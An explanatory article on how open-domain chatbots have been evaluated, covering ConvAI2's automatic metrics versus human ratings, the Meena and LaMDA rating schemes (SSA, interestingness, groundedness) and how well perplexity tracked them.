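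The task was small talk between two strangers getting acquainted. Each had a persona, a list of about five sentences such as "I like to ski" and "I hate Mexican food", and neither could see the other's. The training data, called Persona-Chat, consists of 17,878 such conversations between paid online workers. The organisers commissioned another 1,015 conversations with 100 new personas and kept them hidden for testing.

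### Three automatic metrics and a human round

The organisers computed perplexity on the replies that people had written. For Hits@1, a chatbot received 20 candidate replies, the recorded one and 19 random ones, and had to rank the recorded one first. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The third metric, F1, measures word overlap with the recorded reply. Unlike BLEU, it ignores word order, and it combines precision P (the share of the chatbot's words that occur in the recorded reply) with recall R (the share of the recorded reply's words that occur in the chatbot's):

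F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The organisers ranked each team by its best placing on any one metric and invited the top seven to the human round, of which six took part. Raters on Mechanical Turk received a persona, chatted with a chatbot for four to six turns each, and then rated how much they had enjoyed talking to it from 1 to 4. Each chatbot had 100 such conversations. To account for differences in raters' leniency, the organisers adjusted the scores with a method from *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018), which estimates each rater's leniency together with each chatbot's quality. The adjustment did not change the order.

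| | Perplexity | Hits@1 (%) | F1 (%) | Engagingness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | – | – | 3.48 |
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| Organisers' baseline | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.6 |

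Hugging Face had the best score of the 23 teams on every automatic metric. Human raters placed it second, 0.43 points behind Lost in Conversation, a difference the organisers report as statistically significant.

Of the automatic scores, F1 agreed least with the human ratings. ADAPT Centre had the second-best F1 of all the entrants and the lowest human rating. The organisers' baseline, which picks its replies from a stored collection, had the lowest F1 in the table, yet raters preferred it to three of the six finalists. Across the six chatbots with both scores, Spearman's correlation between F1 and engagingness is 0.14.

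Lost in Conversation's win over Hugging Face is not a clean test of perplexity, because Lost in Conversation has no perplexity score. Its model may have predicted the test text better or worse than Hugging Face's. Only 12 of the 23 teams have a perplexity score. A chatbot that picks stored replies may not assign probabilities to words, but Lost in Conversation composes its own replies, and the organisers do not explain why its score is missing.

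Four of the rated chatbots have a perplexity score. Among them, lower perplexity mostly went with a higher rating (Spearman correlation −0.8), but a random ordering of four chatbots would match the ratings at least that well one time in six. Most of the agreement comes from Hugging Face, whose perplexity is far below the rest. The other three have similar perplexities, which were little help in predicting their ratings. Happy Minions had a lower perplexity than Mohd Shadab Alam, 29.01 against 29.94, but its rating was 0.41 points lower. ADAPT Centre's perplexity was only 5% higher than Mohd Shadab Alam's, but its rating was 0.73 points lower, a bigger gap than the one that decided the competition.

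One of ADAPT Centre's conversations suggests how a chatbot with the best automatic scores could fail to win. The team's chatbot told its partner "i love scuba diving yesterday", and a moment later "i love to swim yesterday". In conversation, an error in one reply can carry over into the next, which the perplexity test cannot detect.

Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) describe the Hugging Face entry in *TransferTransfo* and suggest that its perplexity is so low partly because of the data. Many conversations open with the same greetings, and many replies copy lines from the persona, so a model that has learned these two patterns will predict a good share of the test text well. Perplexity also depends on which text is used for testing. One of the organisers' other baselines scored 35.07 on the public validation data and 29.8 on the hidden test data, a difference more than twice the spread between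 the three chatbots near 30.

Hugging Face and Lost in Conversation both started from GPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained on books, so they differed in their further training and decoding. Wolf and colleagues used beam search with some sampling, keeping four partial replies at a time, and blocked word sequences copied from the persona or earlier replies. They ranked the finished candidates partly by a second score, for how well each fitted as the next reply. Giving this score more weight made the chatbot stick more closely to its persona and made its conversation less varied. None of these decoding choices affects perplexity.

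A later paper could have supplied the winner's missing perplexity but did not report any. *Large-Scale Transfer Learning for Natural Language Generation* (Golovanov, Kurbanov and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of adapting GPT to Persona-Chat. Its co-authors included Alexander Tselousov, who hosts the winner's code, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. The paper reported BLEU scores between 2.5% and 2.8%, along with other overlap and diversity metrics, but no human ratings.

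### The constant reply

During the competition the organisers discovered that a chatbot could beat every entrant on F1 by always replying "i am you to do and your is like", which they made by stringing together frequent words from the training data. This reply had an F1 of 19.6% on the hidden test data, against 19.5% for Hugging Face, and 20.5% against 19.1% on the validation data.

The trick works because short replies in small talk share mostly common words. In one recorded conversation, one person asks whether the other watches *Game of Thrones*, and the answer is "No, I do not have much time for TV." The constant reply shares "i" and "do" with this answer. Both have nine words, so precision and recall are both 2/9, and F1 is 22%. A sensible reply such as "sadly i never watch television" shares only "i", so its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1/9 and its F1 is 14%. The trick works less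 well on BLEU-2, because scrambled words form few matching pairs, but BLEU-2 also underrates good answers that use different words, as the 2016 test showed.

Hits@1 had a related weakness. Most chatbots' scores fell when the organisers added the partner's last message to the list of candidate replies. The chatbots had probably learned that a reply tends to share words with the message before it, and an exact copy shares all of them. Hugging Face's chatbot resisted this best, but its score fell too.

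### Why Hugging Face lost

The organisers first compared simple statistics of the conversations, which did not explain the raters' preference. Hugging Face's replies were slightly longer than the winner's and repeated three-word sequences less than a quarter as often. Of its replies, 97% were unique across all conversations, compared with 86% for Lost in Conversation. (A user who came back every day might notice the winner's stock answers, but each rater saw only one short chat.)

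To understand the result better, they then rated a random sample of conversations with the two leading chatbots again, without knowing which chatbot was which. In this sample, the Mechanical Turk raters had given Lost in Conversation an average of 3.29 and Hugging Face 2.80. One of the new judges gave them 2.78 and 2.47, and the other 2.71 and 2.00. Both were stricter than the original raters but preferred the same chatbot.

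The judges complained that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it opened a reply with a question word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans. In one conversation it asked "what is your favorite rock? mine is rock", and later "do you have any pets? do you have pets?" The organisers tentatively concluded that the questions had kept it from winning, particularly those unrelated to what came before. This was a guess after the fact, based on two chatbots that differed in many other ways.

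Perplexity does not detect a chatbot's habit of asking too many questions, even when the habit is severe. Suppose that people ask a question 30% of the time at every turn. A model that matches the probabilities of their replies exactly gives questions a total probability of 30%, and no model can have a lower expected perplexity. But a decoder that searches for the most probable reply may still choose a question every time, because questions like "what do you do for a living?" are so common that each is more probable than any particular statement. Perplexity is also calculated on recorded conversations between two people, so it does not measure what the model would do after asking four questions in a row itself.

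The same holds for contradictions. One finalist said it was a professional runner and then said it was not very athletic, although each sentence is likely on its own in Persona-Chat.

### The organisers' defence of automatic metrics

Dinan and colleagues wanted to keep automatic metrics. A chatbot has to learn from recorded data before anyone talks to it, and this training requires a quantity to optimise. An untrained model scores badly on all three metrics, and they argue that training it to improve any of them will also improve its human ratings. The difficulty comes later, when developers compare fairly similar chatbots. The competition had too few rated chatbots to measure the correlations between the metrics and human ratings in any depth.

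The organizers also needed the metrics to cut the 23 entrants to a number that people could rate. This is a fair practical argument, but nobody rated the other 16 chatbots, so the results cannot show whether the cut removed a good one. A team whose chatbot gave only the constant reply would have come first on F1 and qualified for the human round.

Some of the human ratings were also unusable. Besides the paid raters, the organisers invited volunteers to talk to the chatbots on Facebook Messenger and Telegram, which is closer to ordinary use. Many of these "wild" conversations were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, while another had a coherent chat about dogs and gave a 4. The organisers had no systematic way to separate the serious ratings from the rest, so they discarded all the volunteers' ratings.

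### Changing one habit at a time

Two of the organisers, Douwe Kiela and Jason Weston, took part in a follow-up study that could test the conjecture about questions. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) compared 28 versions of a chatbot built for Persona-Chat. The versions differed in how much they repeated themselves, how rare their words were, how closely they stuck to the partner's last message, and how often they asked questions. More than 100 raters chatted with each version for six turns and answered eight questions, including the competition's question about enjoyment.

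See and colleagues controlled repetition during decoding, with no further training. At each step, the decoder adds a bonus or penalty to the log-probability of every possible next word *w*:

score(*w*) = log P(*w*) + weight × feature(*w*)

The feature might be 1 if *w* would complete a word pair that the chatbot used in an earlier reply, and 0 otherwise. A weight of −3.5 then has the same effect as dividing the word's probability by 33. To control how often the chatbot asked questions, they used conditional training instead. During training, they gave the model a label for how often replies in a group contained a question mark, so that they could later request, for example, questions in 70% of its replies.

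Reducing repetition made the most difference. With ordinary beam search, 47% of the word pairs in the chatbot's replies had already occurred in its earlier replies, compared with 5% in human conversations. Penalising repeated pairs and blocking repeated content words brought this below 1%, and engagingness rose from 2.29 to 2.82. (These scores and those below are adjusted for generous raters.) Raters also found the chatbot more fluent, more interesting and a better listener. The trained model, which had a validation perplexity of 26.83, was the same throughout.

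This comes closer to a test of perplexity than the contest between Hugging Face and Lost in Conversation. Hugging Face's chatbot had a perplexity of 17.51 on the same validation data and a rating of 2.68. The chatbot with controlled repetition had a much worse perplexity but a higher unadjusted rating, 2.89. The two models split text differently and were rated by different people. However, See and colleagues' raters do not seem to have been more lenient, since they gave human partners 3.31, while the competition's raters gave them 3.48.

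The decoding procedure also largely determined how many questions the chatbot asked. The same model asked one in 6% of its replies under greedy decoding and in 81% under beam search. In the human conversations, 29% of replies contained a question. See and colleagues then varied the rate while keeping repetition low:

| Replies with a question | Engagingness | Listening | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
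| 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.46 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.46 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.40 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.35 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.35 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.19 |
| Human partners | 3.04 | 3.32 | 3.35 |

Each score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so most differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. The best rate for engagingness was about 66%, more than twice the human rate. When the chatbot asked a question in almost every reply, only 11.9% of raters said it asked too many questions.

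These results weaken the organisers' conjecture, at least in its simple form. Going from the best rate to almost nothing but questions lowered the score by 0.25 points, and Hugging Face had lost by 0.43, so the number of questions alone probably does not explain its loss. The kind of question may also matter. See and colleagues' model generally asked questions at suitable times, and the decoder kept it from repeating itself, whereas Hugging Face's chatbot asked about pets twice in a single message. See and colleagues did not test badly timed questions separately. They also point out that people in Persona-Chat are told to get to know each other, and that constant questions may be less welcome elsewhere.

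Specificity also worked best at a moderate level. The uncontrolled chatbot could be generic, answering someone who was studying law with "That sounds like a lot of fun!" Rewarding rare words until they were as common as in human replies gave an engagingness score of 2.96. Doubling the weight on rare words lowered the score to 2.39, because the chatbot began to produce nonsense. Making replies more closely related to the partner's last message brought no gain. See and colleagues had looked through 100 examples and picked a setting that seemed more responsive, but raters judged the chatbot a slightly worse listener with it.

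The rating scale concealed how much specificity affected interestingness. Raters gave the more specific chatbot 2.94 for interestingness, only slightly more than the 2.84 they gave the version without specificity control. But when See and colleagues showed other raters one conversation from each and asked which chatbot was more interesting, 75.5% chose the specific one. The researchers suspect that the raters who used the scale had partly judged the task instead of the chatbot.

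### Enjoyable but not human

The most engaging version scored 2.99, close to the 3.04 of human partners. On humanness, where raters said whether they thought they had talked to a bot or a person, it scored 2.35 and human partners scored 3.35. No version scored above 2.62 on humanness. See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be enjoyable without being human-like.

Part of the explanation may be that one odd reply can reveal a chatbot without spoiling six turns of small talk. Asking questions could also affect the two scores differently. In the table, humanness tends to fall as the question rate rises, while engagingness rises until the rate reaches about two thirds, although both trends are small compared with the noise. The human partners also did not set a high standard for enjoyment, since they were strangers working from a list of invented facts and averaged about a point below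 the maximum. A chatbot that comes close to them on this task would not necessarily be as enjoyable to talk to as a friend, or even as a stranger in an unscripted conversation.

### The same metrics in 2026

Researchers still report the ConvAI2 metrics. In *PsyAgent*, Meng and Chen (2026) gave language models detailed personality profiles and reported the models' perplexity, Hits@1, F1 and BLEU-4 on the competition's validation data. The highest F1 was 16.3%, below the 20.5% that the constant reply had reached on the same data, though the two calculations may differ in detail. The lowest perplexity was 26.8, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, well above the 17.51 that Hugging Face's much smaller model had achieved in 2018. The models' vocabularies differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Hugging Face trained its model on Persona-Chat, while Meng and Chen trained theirs on other material.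 They also ran a study with human raters, but it used different conversations, so it does not show whether the ConvAI2 metrics agreed with the human ratings.

Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, re-examined LAPDOG, a 2023 chatbot that looks up short stories to enrich its persona. Its developers had used F1, BLEU and a third overlap score to train it and to show that it beat a version without stories. Zhang and Traum found that the original code dropped some turns of each conversation and assigned others to the wrong speaker. With the full conversations restored, LAPDOG had a slightly higher F1 than the simpler version, 18.1% against 17.2%, but a lower average rating from two people and two language models, 2.43 against 2.71 out of 5. The difference in ratings was not significant. F1 had average correlations of 0.09 and 0.19 with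 the two human raters' scores. These correlations are very rough because they come from only 20 conversations, and even the two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other.

*YIELD* (2026), which deals with chatbots that draw information out of people, uses perplexity more narrowly. Perplexity and average reply length measure how closely a model follows the language of real human questioners, while other metrics measure whether the chatbot does its job.

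## Meena rated against other chatbots in 2020

The ConvAI2 chatbots all did the same task, small talk with an assigned persona. In January 2020, Adiwardana and colleagues at Google rated very different kinds of chatbots, as well as people, on one scale. Their own chatbot, Meena, was the largest neural chatbot up to then, with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations to predict each message from up to seven earlier ones. GPT-2, OpenAI's best-known language model at the time, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on less than an eighth as much text.

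Google compared Meena with four other chatbots. Pandorabots built Mitsuku largely from hand-written rules, and it had won the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for human-like chatbots, five times. Cleverbot reuses lines from its past conversations with users. Microsoft designed XiaoIce, a Mandarin-speaking chatbot that combines many components, to keep people coming back over months. DialoGPT, also from Microsoft, is a neural model like Meena, and the version Google tested had 762 million parameters.

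### Two questions about every reply

A rater first decides whether the reply makes sense in the conversation. A reply fails if it is confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, or if it contradicts an earlier one, such as by claiming to dislike films after naming science fiction as a favourite film genre. If the reply makes sense, the rater then decides whether it is specific to the context. In response to "I love tennis", a reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific, but "That's nice" is not, because it would fit dozens of other statements. A reply that makes no sense counts as not specific. Sensibleness is the percentage of replies that make sense, specificity is the percentage that are specific, and SSA is the mean of the two.

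Under these rules, a specific reply earns one point, a sensible but generic reply earns half a point, and nonsense earns nothing. This is nearly the same as the 0-to-2 scale that *An Affect-Rich Neural Conversational Model* had used two years earlier, with each score halved. Asking two yes-or-no questions has the advantage of recording nonsensical and generic replies separately.

Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot to show why specificity is needed. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

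The second question ranks the two chatbots correctly, but the penalty for dullness is mild. A chatbot that never says anything specific can still score 50%, and GenericBot's 35% is higher than the 31% that XiaoIce scored in free conversation, although the two scores come from different tests and are not directly comparable. GenericBot would have scored zero under a geometric mean, like the one in BLEU.

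The static test uses 1,477 fixed conversation openings, which Adiwardana and colleagues call the Mini-Turing Benchmark. Of these, 315 have one message, 500 have two and 662 have three. Some of the first messages came from questions that Vinyals and Le had asked their chatbot, and others came from Loebner Prize transcripts. Five crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, labelled each reply.

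In one example from outside the benchmark, a speaker names Fiji as their favourite island, and the other speaker asks what is nice about it. Meena's answer, "Just a beautiful place", was labelled sensible but not specific. Cleverbot's answer, "The title is self explanatory", was labelled neither. GenericBot's "I don't know" was also labelled not sensible, presumably because the speaker had just chosen the island.

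In the interactive test, crowd workers talked with a chatbot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns, counting both sides, and labelled each of its replies. Adiwardana and colleagues planned 100 conversations per chatbot, though DialoGPT had 300 and Cleverbot 195. They told the workers that they were talking to an experimental chatbot, so that the workers would judge the replies rather than try to detect a machine, as judges do in a Turing test.

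### The scores

| Interactive test | Sensibleness (%) | Specificity (%) | SSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 75 | 86 |
| Meena (full) | – | – | 79 |
| Meena (base) | – | – | 72 |
| Mitsuku | 72 | 40 | 56 |
| Cleverbot | 68 | 45 | 56 |
| DialoGPT | 57 | 39 | 48 |
| XiaoIce | 45 | 17 | 31 |

The base version of Meena is the trained model with a simple decoding procedure, and the full version adds better decoding and a filter against repetition. Adiwardana and colleagues compared SSA with perplexity across versions of Meena and found a strong correlation. They could not have included Mitsuku in that comparison because it has no perplexity. Raters need only the replies, so they can score rule-based chatbots, chatbots that reuse stored lines, neural models and people on the same scale.

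Sensibleness and specificity, scored separately, also show developers where a chatbot falls short. Mitsuku and Cleverbot have the same SSA, but 28% of Mitsuku's replies made no sense and 32% were sensible but generic, compared with 32% and 23% of Cleverbot's. Only 3% of human replies made no sense, but 22% were sensible but generic, which Adiwardana and colleagues attribute to a momentary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge.

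A low sensibleness score is harder to act on because the label doesn't record whether the reply contradicted an earlier one, ignored the question or got a fact wrong. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey of rating questions, leaves sensibleness out of its recommended list because sensibleness mixes several criteria already on the list. Adiwardana and colleagues themselves suggest that later work could split sensibleness up.

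The choice of test changed one of the rankings. DialoGPT scored 51% in the static test and 48% in the interactive one, while Cleverbot rose from 44% to 56% and overtook it. Most of Cleverbot's gain came from specificity, which went from 28% to 45%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that Cleverbot did better because it can steer free conversation toward topics it handles well, and because greetings and goodbyes, which it gets right, make up a good part of the replies in conversations as short as 14 turns. Steering is arguably a real conversational skill, but the large share of greetings and goodbyes is a flaw in the test, since people don't use chatbots for them.

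### How far the ratings can be trusted

Raters agreed less about specificity than about sensibleness. On replies from the Meena models, they gave the same specificity label 66% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, compared with 76% and 0.42 for sensibleness. The specificity figures imply that raters labelling at random, with the same frequencies, would have agreed about 51% of the time, so a specificity label on a single reply is only moderately better than a random one. Some labels are also hard to defend. In one conversation, a speaker asks how the other knows that they read a lot and whether they look nerdy. DialoGPT's answer, "I know because you look like your mom", counted as both sensible and specific.

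The averages are much steadier. Adiwardana and colleagues ran the static and interactive tests seven times each on the base version of Meena, sampling new replies each time. SSA had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in the static test and 1 in the interactive test. Two interactive sessions with Cleverbot also differed by only about a point. By this measure, the 8-point gap between Cleverbot and DialoGPT is much larger than the variation between runs.

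Repeating a test with the same kind of rater does not show how the traits those raters share affect the scores. In one small check with different raters, four Google employees who were native Mandarin speakers relabelled 25 of the XiaoIce conversations without knowing the crowd workers' results. Their labels gave an SSA of 36%, compared with 31% from the crowd workers. Part of this difference may come from the choice of conversations, but it is several times the variation between runs.

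Adiwardana and colleagues also checked whether SSA measures human likeness, as they intended. They showed crowd workers the static replies again and asked only whether each looked like something a person might say. Across the chatbots, with humans included as one data point, the R² between these labels and SSA was 0.96.

That strongly supports SSA as a whole, but not the inclusion of specificity. Sensibleness alone had an R² of 0.99 with the "human-like" labels and specificity alone had 0.89, so adding the second question made the match slightly worse. This makes sense, because people also give unspecific replies such as "I don't know". The reasons to include specificity are GenericBot and the wish for a chatbot that is not boring. The "human-like" label is also a much lower bar than the humanness question in the study by See and colleagues, because it applied to any single reply that a person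 might have written, whereas their raters judged an entire conversation.

### Was the comparison fair?

The Register (2020), a technology news site, said Google had devised a scoring system and then won under it, and advised readers to take the result with "a massive pinch of salt". Adiwardana and colleagues chose their questions in pilot studies before testing any of the chatbots, so they did not pick them to suit the results. But they tuned the full version's decoding by measuring its SSA, an opportunity none of the rivals had. The base version's 72% is therefore the fairer figure for comparison, and it is still 16 points above the best rival's score.

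Several rivals were also tested under worse conditions, most of which Adiwardana and colleagues disclose. XiaoIce had the most serious problems. It had no public API, so 29 Google volunteers talked to it through Weibo, a Chinese social network, and most of them shared one account. XiaoIce builds a profile of each user, and its developers confirmed that sharing an account damages the profile. They recommended waiting at least an hour between users, which the volunteers did not always do. The volunteers also had no clear way to erase the chatbot's memory between conversations, and Weibo was running a reduced version of XiaoIce at the time. Its score of 31% is therefore a poor measure of XiaoIce at its best.

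The 43 volunteers who chatted with Mitsuku used the free version on its website, not the version that had won the Loebner Prize. Microsoft had not released DialoGPT's decoding program, so Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a substitute from the published description, using top-k sampling with *k* = 10. They also lacked the second model that DialoGPT's developers used to pick the best of several candidate replies. This could matter a good deal, since choosing among 20 candidates instead of taking the first raised Meena's SSA by about 10 points. A gain of that size would have put DialoGPT slightly ahead of Mitsuku and Cleverbot but still well behind Meena.

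The labelling procedure also differed. The crowd workers who talked to Cleverbot, DialoGPT and the Meena models labelled the replies themselves. For conversations with Mitsuku and XiaoIce, and those between two people, five outside workers labelled each reply and the majority decided. Majority voting can shift a score even if every rater has the same standards. If each rater has a 30% chance of calling a reply specific, a majority of five will do so only 16% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority will do so 84% of the time. Majority voting may therefore have lowered the specificity scores of XiaoIce and Mitsuku and raised those of humans. Adiwardana and colleagues do not estimate the effect, which depends on how many replies were borderline.

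In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Facebook researchers Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) introduced BlenderBot, a competitor that raters preferred to Meena in direct comparisons. The researchers also objected that Google employees held the conversations with Meena and knew which chatbot they were talking to, as greetings like "Hi Meena!" in the published conversations show.

Google's own description is different. Adiwardana and colleagues write that crowd workers did the interactive evaluation. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), the blog post that announced Meena, also calls the conversations crowd-sourced. But an appendix to the Meena paper attributes the published conversations, which are with the full version, to company volunteers. Roller and colleagues had only these conversations to go by. Their objection is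 correct for the published conversations and may also apply to the 79% that the appendix reports for the full version. It probably does not apply to the base version's 72%.

It is also unclear how much the employees' knowledge would have helped Meena. Every participant knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the volunteers who talked to Mitsuku and XiaoIce knew which one. A friendly employee might have kept to easy topics, though in one published conversation the volunteer asks Meena whether it is lying.

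Roller and colleagues' stronger complaint is that Google had not released the model, the 1,477 openings or the exact wording of the questions. Without these, no outsider could repeat the test. Google did not offer a public demonstration either, and Adiwardana and Luong explained that it needed to work on safety and bias first.

The human score of 86% should also be read with some caution, because it comes from 21 employees who talked with one another and knew their partner was a person. People talking to a chatbot occasionally say odd things to test its limits, which makes it harder to reply sensibly, and the employees had no reason to do this to each other. The gap between Meena and "human level" is therefore partly due to the difference in how people talked to each.

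*Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) used SSA to rate a chatbot that had a fixed role and spoke a different language from Meena. The paper also describes an exact comparison with the Meena scores as difficult, and it gives a new estimate of the human score based on 100 transcribed phone calls.

Pandorabots responded to the new chatbots by holding an online "Bot Battle" between BlenderBot and Kuki (formerly Mitsuku). Kuki won with 79% of the votes, VentureBeat reported. The company said its real aim was to get the industry to agree on a common way of evaluating chatbots. There was a good argument for this, since Google and Pandorabots had each won a contest they had organised themselves.

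### What SSA leaves out

Volunteers who chatted with XiaoIce said it showed empathy and a fun personality, even when its replies had little to do with the conversation. SSA measures neither quality. Adiwardana and colleagues list empathy, humour, deep reasoning and the discussion of knowledge as qualities that could also be rated. The fixed openings are mostly small talk, with no arithmetic or factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. Conversations of at most 28 turns also do little to test a chatbot's memory.

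A factually wrong reply should formally be rated as not sensible, but raters used common sense and did not look anything up, so they could catch only errors they recognised. In one published conversation, Meena claimed to live in southern Arizona, where there was "plenty of surfing to be had". Many people would notice that Arizona has no coast, but far fewer would notice a wrong date or name. A false detail also makes a reply more specific, just as a true one does.

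Two years later, Google researchers encountered this problem in a larger model. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters; at least four of the researchers had also worked on Meena. When LaMDA was asked about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. The claim makes sense, is specific and sounds interesting, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

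### The ratings for LaMDA

Thoppilan and colleagues kept the two SSA questions and added a third, on interestingness, because they had found that sensibleness and specificity no longer captured the quality of better models. For example, a chatbot asked how to throw a ball might answer that you pick it up and then throw it, which makes sense and is specific, but a better answer describes how to hold the ball and swing the arm. Raters were told to call a reply interesting if it would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. As before, a reply had to pass each question to reach the next one. The pilot studies for Meena had found that additional questions gave no extra information, so this one seems to have become necessary as chatbots improved.

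Two other ratings dealt with possible harm and with truth:

- **Safety** is the share of replies that break none of a list of rules, for example against dangerous advice, slurs and misinformation. Raters judged replies to 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot.
- **Groundedness** is the share of replies with claims about the outside world that authoritative sources can support, out of all replies that make such claims. Raters had to look the claims up.

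A chatbot could get a high groundedness score by making very few claims, much as GenericBot got a high sensibleness score. Thoppilan and colleagues therefore also report informativeness, the share of all replies that make supported claims. A reply like "That's a great idea" leaves groundedness unchanged but lowers informativeness.

They rated models of three sizes, first after ordinary training on text ("pre-trained") and then after further training with human ratings and a search tool ("LaMDA"). For the first three qualities they used the same 1,477 openings as the Meena study, with five raters per reply. All figures are percentages:

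| Model and parameters | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Pre-trained, 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| Pre-trained, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
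| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Making the pre-trained model almost 70 times larger, with no other change, added surprisingly little to quality: 3.6 points of sensibleness and 3.3 of specificity. Groundedness gained 12.9 points, more than any of the three quality ratings, and safety gained 3.2, about as much as sensibleness. The share of unsafe replies fell by a fifth, and the share of senseless ones by about a seventh. These figures give little support to Thoppilan and colleagues' conclusion that size improves quality but does less for safety and groundedness, although safety and groundedness did stay well below the level of human replies.

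The further training made a much bigger difference. With it, the smallest model outscored the largest pre-trained one on everything except groundedness. Part of the method was to teach the model to predict how raters would label its own candidate replies. It discarded candidates that were likely to be unsafe and ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where P is the predicted probability of each label. The ratings had thus become a target of training as well as a test. New raters did judge the replies, so the gains are real on these questions, but they may not carry over to qualities that nobody asked about.

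The table also shows that SSA scores are hard to compare between studies. The largest pre-trained LaMDA model averages 65% on sensibleness and specificity, while Meena (base) scored about 72% on the same openings with a fiftieth of the parameters and a similar decoding procedure. Some of the difference may be due to the training text, which was entirely conversations for Meena but only half conversations for LaMDA. The rest may be due to the raters. LaMDA's raters were told to choose the negative label whenever they were in doubt, and Google never published the full instructions for Meena's.

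LaMDA's replies scored higher than human replies on interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues caution against reading too much into this result. The people who wrote the human replies were crowd workers with little training and no extra pay for witty answers. All the safety raters were from the United States, and the researchers did not study how raters disagreed.

None of LaMDA's ratings covered empathy. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025) has raters mark replies they felt an emotional connection to and replies that made them not want to talk to the chatbot again. It still asks them about sensibleness and specificity, and explains specificity with the example of Roger Federer.

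## Why perplexity tracked the ratings of Meena models

An SSA score for one version of Meena required about 100 conversations and at least 700 labelled replies. Collecting these was too slow to repeat after every change to a model, so Google's researchers relied on perplexity for everyday decisions. To see whether the two measures agreed, they also had raters score eight versions of the model. Adiwardana and Luong report that the versions differed in number of layers, number of attention heads (the parts of the network that relate words to one another), training time, and whether they learned directly from the recorded replies or from another model's predictions. Some used the standard Transformer design, while others used the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by an automated search for lower perplexity.

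Versions of Meena with lower perplexity had higher SSA, and the relationship was nearly linear. Adiwardana and colleagues report an R² of 0.93 for the interactive test and 0.94 for the static one. In the static test, perplexity also correlated with sensibleness alone (R² = 0.93) and specificity alone (R² = 0.94). The best version, which became Meena (base), had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%.

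This was the strongest evidence for an automatic metric that any study of open-domain chatbots had produced, and it surprised the researchers, who knew how poorly BLEU had tracked human ratings. People chose their own topics in the interactive test, so the result does not depend on the 1,477 fixed openings. Chance is not a plausible explanation, even with only eight data points. If the model versions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for R² runs from about 0.66 to 0.99.

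Training a model like Meena consists of lowering its perplexity, so Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that a chatbot might reach the human SSA of 86% if developers could lower perplexity further, without the hand-built components that Mitsuku and XiaoIce depend on. They add that it is unclear whether the trend continues at lower values. Perplexity also has a floor well above 1, even for a perfect model of conversation, because people's replies are partly unpredictable. Nobody knows whether SSA would reach 86% before perplexity reached that floor.

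Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, got its high ratings through further training on human ratings. Between 2 and 137 billion parameters, the sensibleness of the pre-trained models rose by 3.6 points, or about 2 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a pre-trained model would need about six more tenfold increases to match the 92.3% that the largest model reached after that further training. Thoppilan and colleagues also estimate that a model without this training might have to be several orders of magnitude larger. Among models trained on the same text, larger ones normally have lower perplexity.

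### What the eight versions had in common

Google trained every version of Meena on the same 867 million context-reply pairs from public social media conversations. The versions also shared a vocabulary of 8,000 word pieces, and Google measured their perplexity on the same kind of conversation. Their perplexities are therefore comparable, which is rarely true of chatbots from different laboratories.

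The Meena versions also shared a decoding procedure, which Adiwardana and colleagues call sample-and-rank. The decoder samples 20 complete replies at a temperature of 0.88 and sends the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Because the procedure was fixed, any difference between the replies of two versions had to come from the models themselves.

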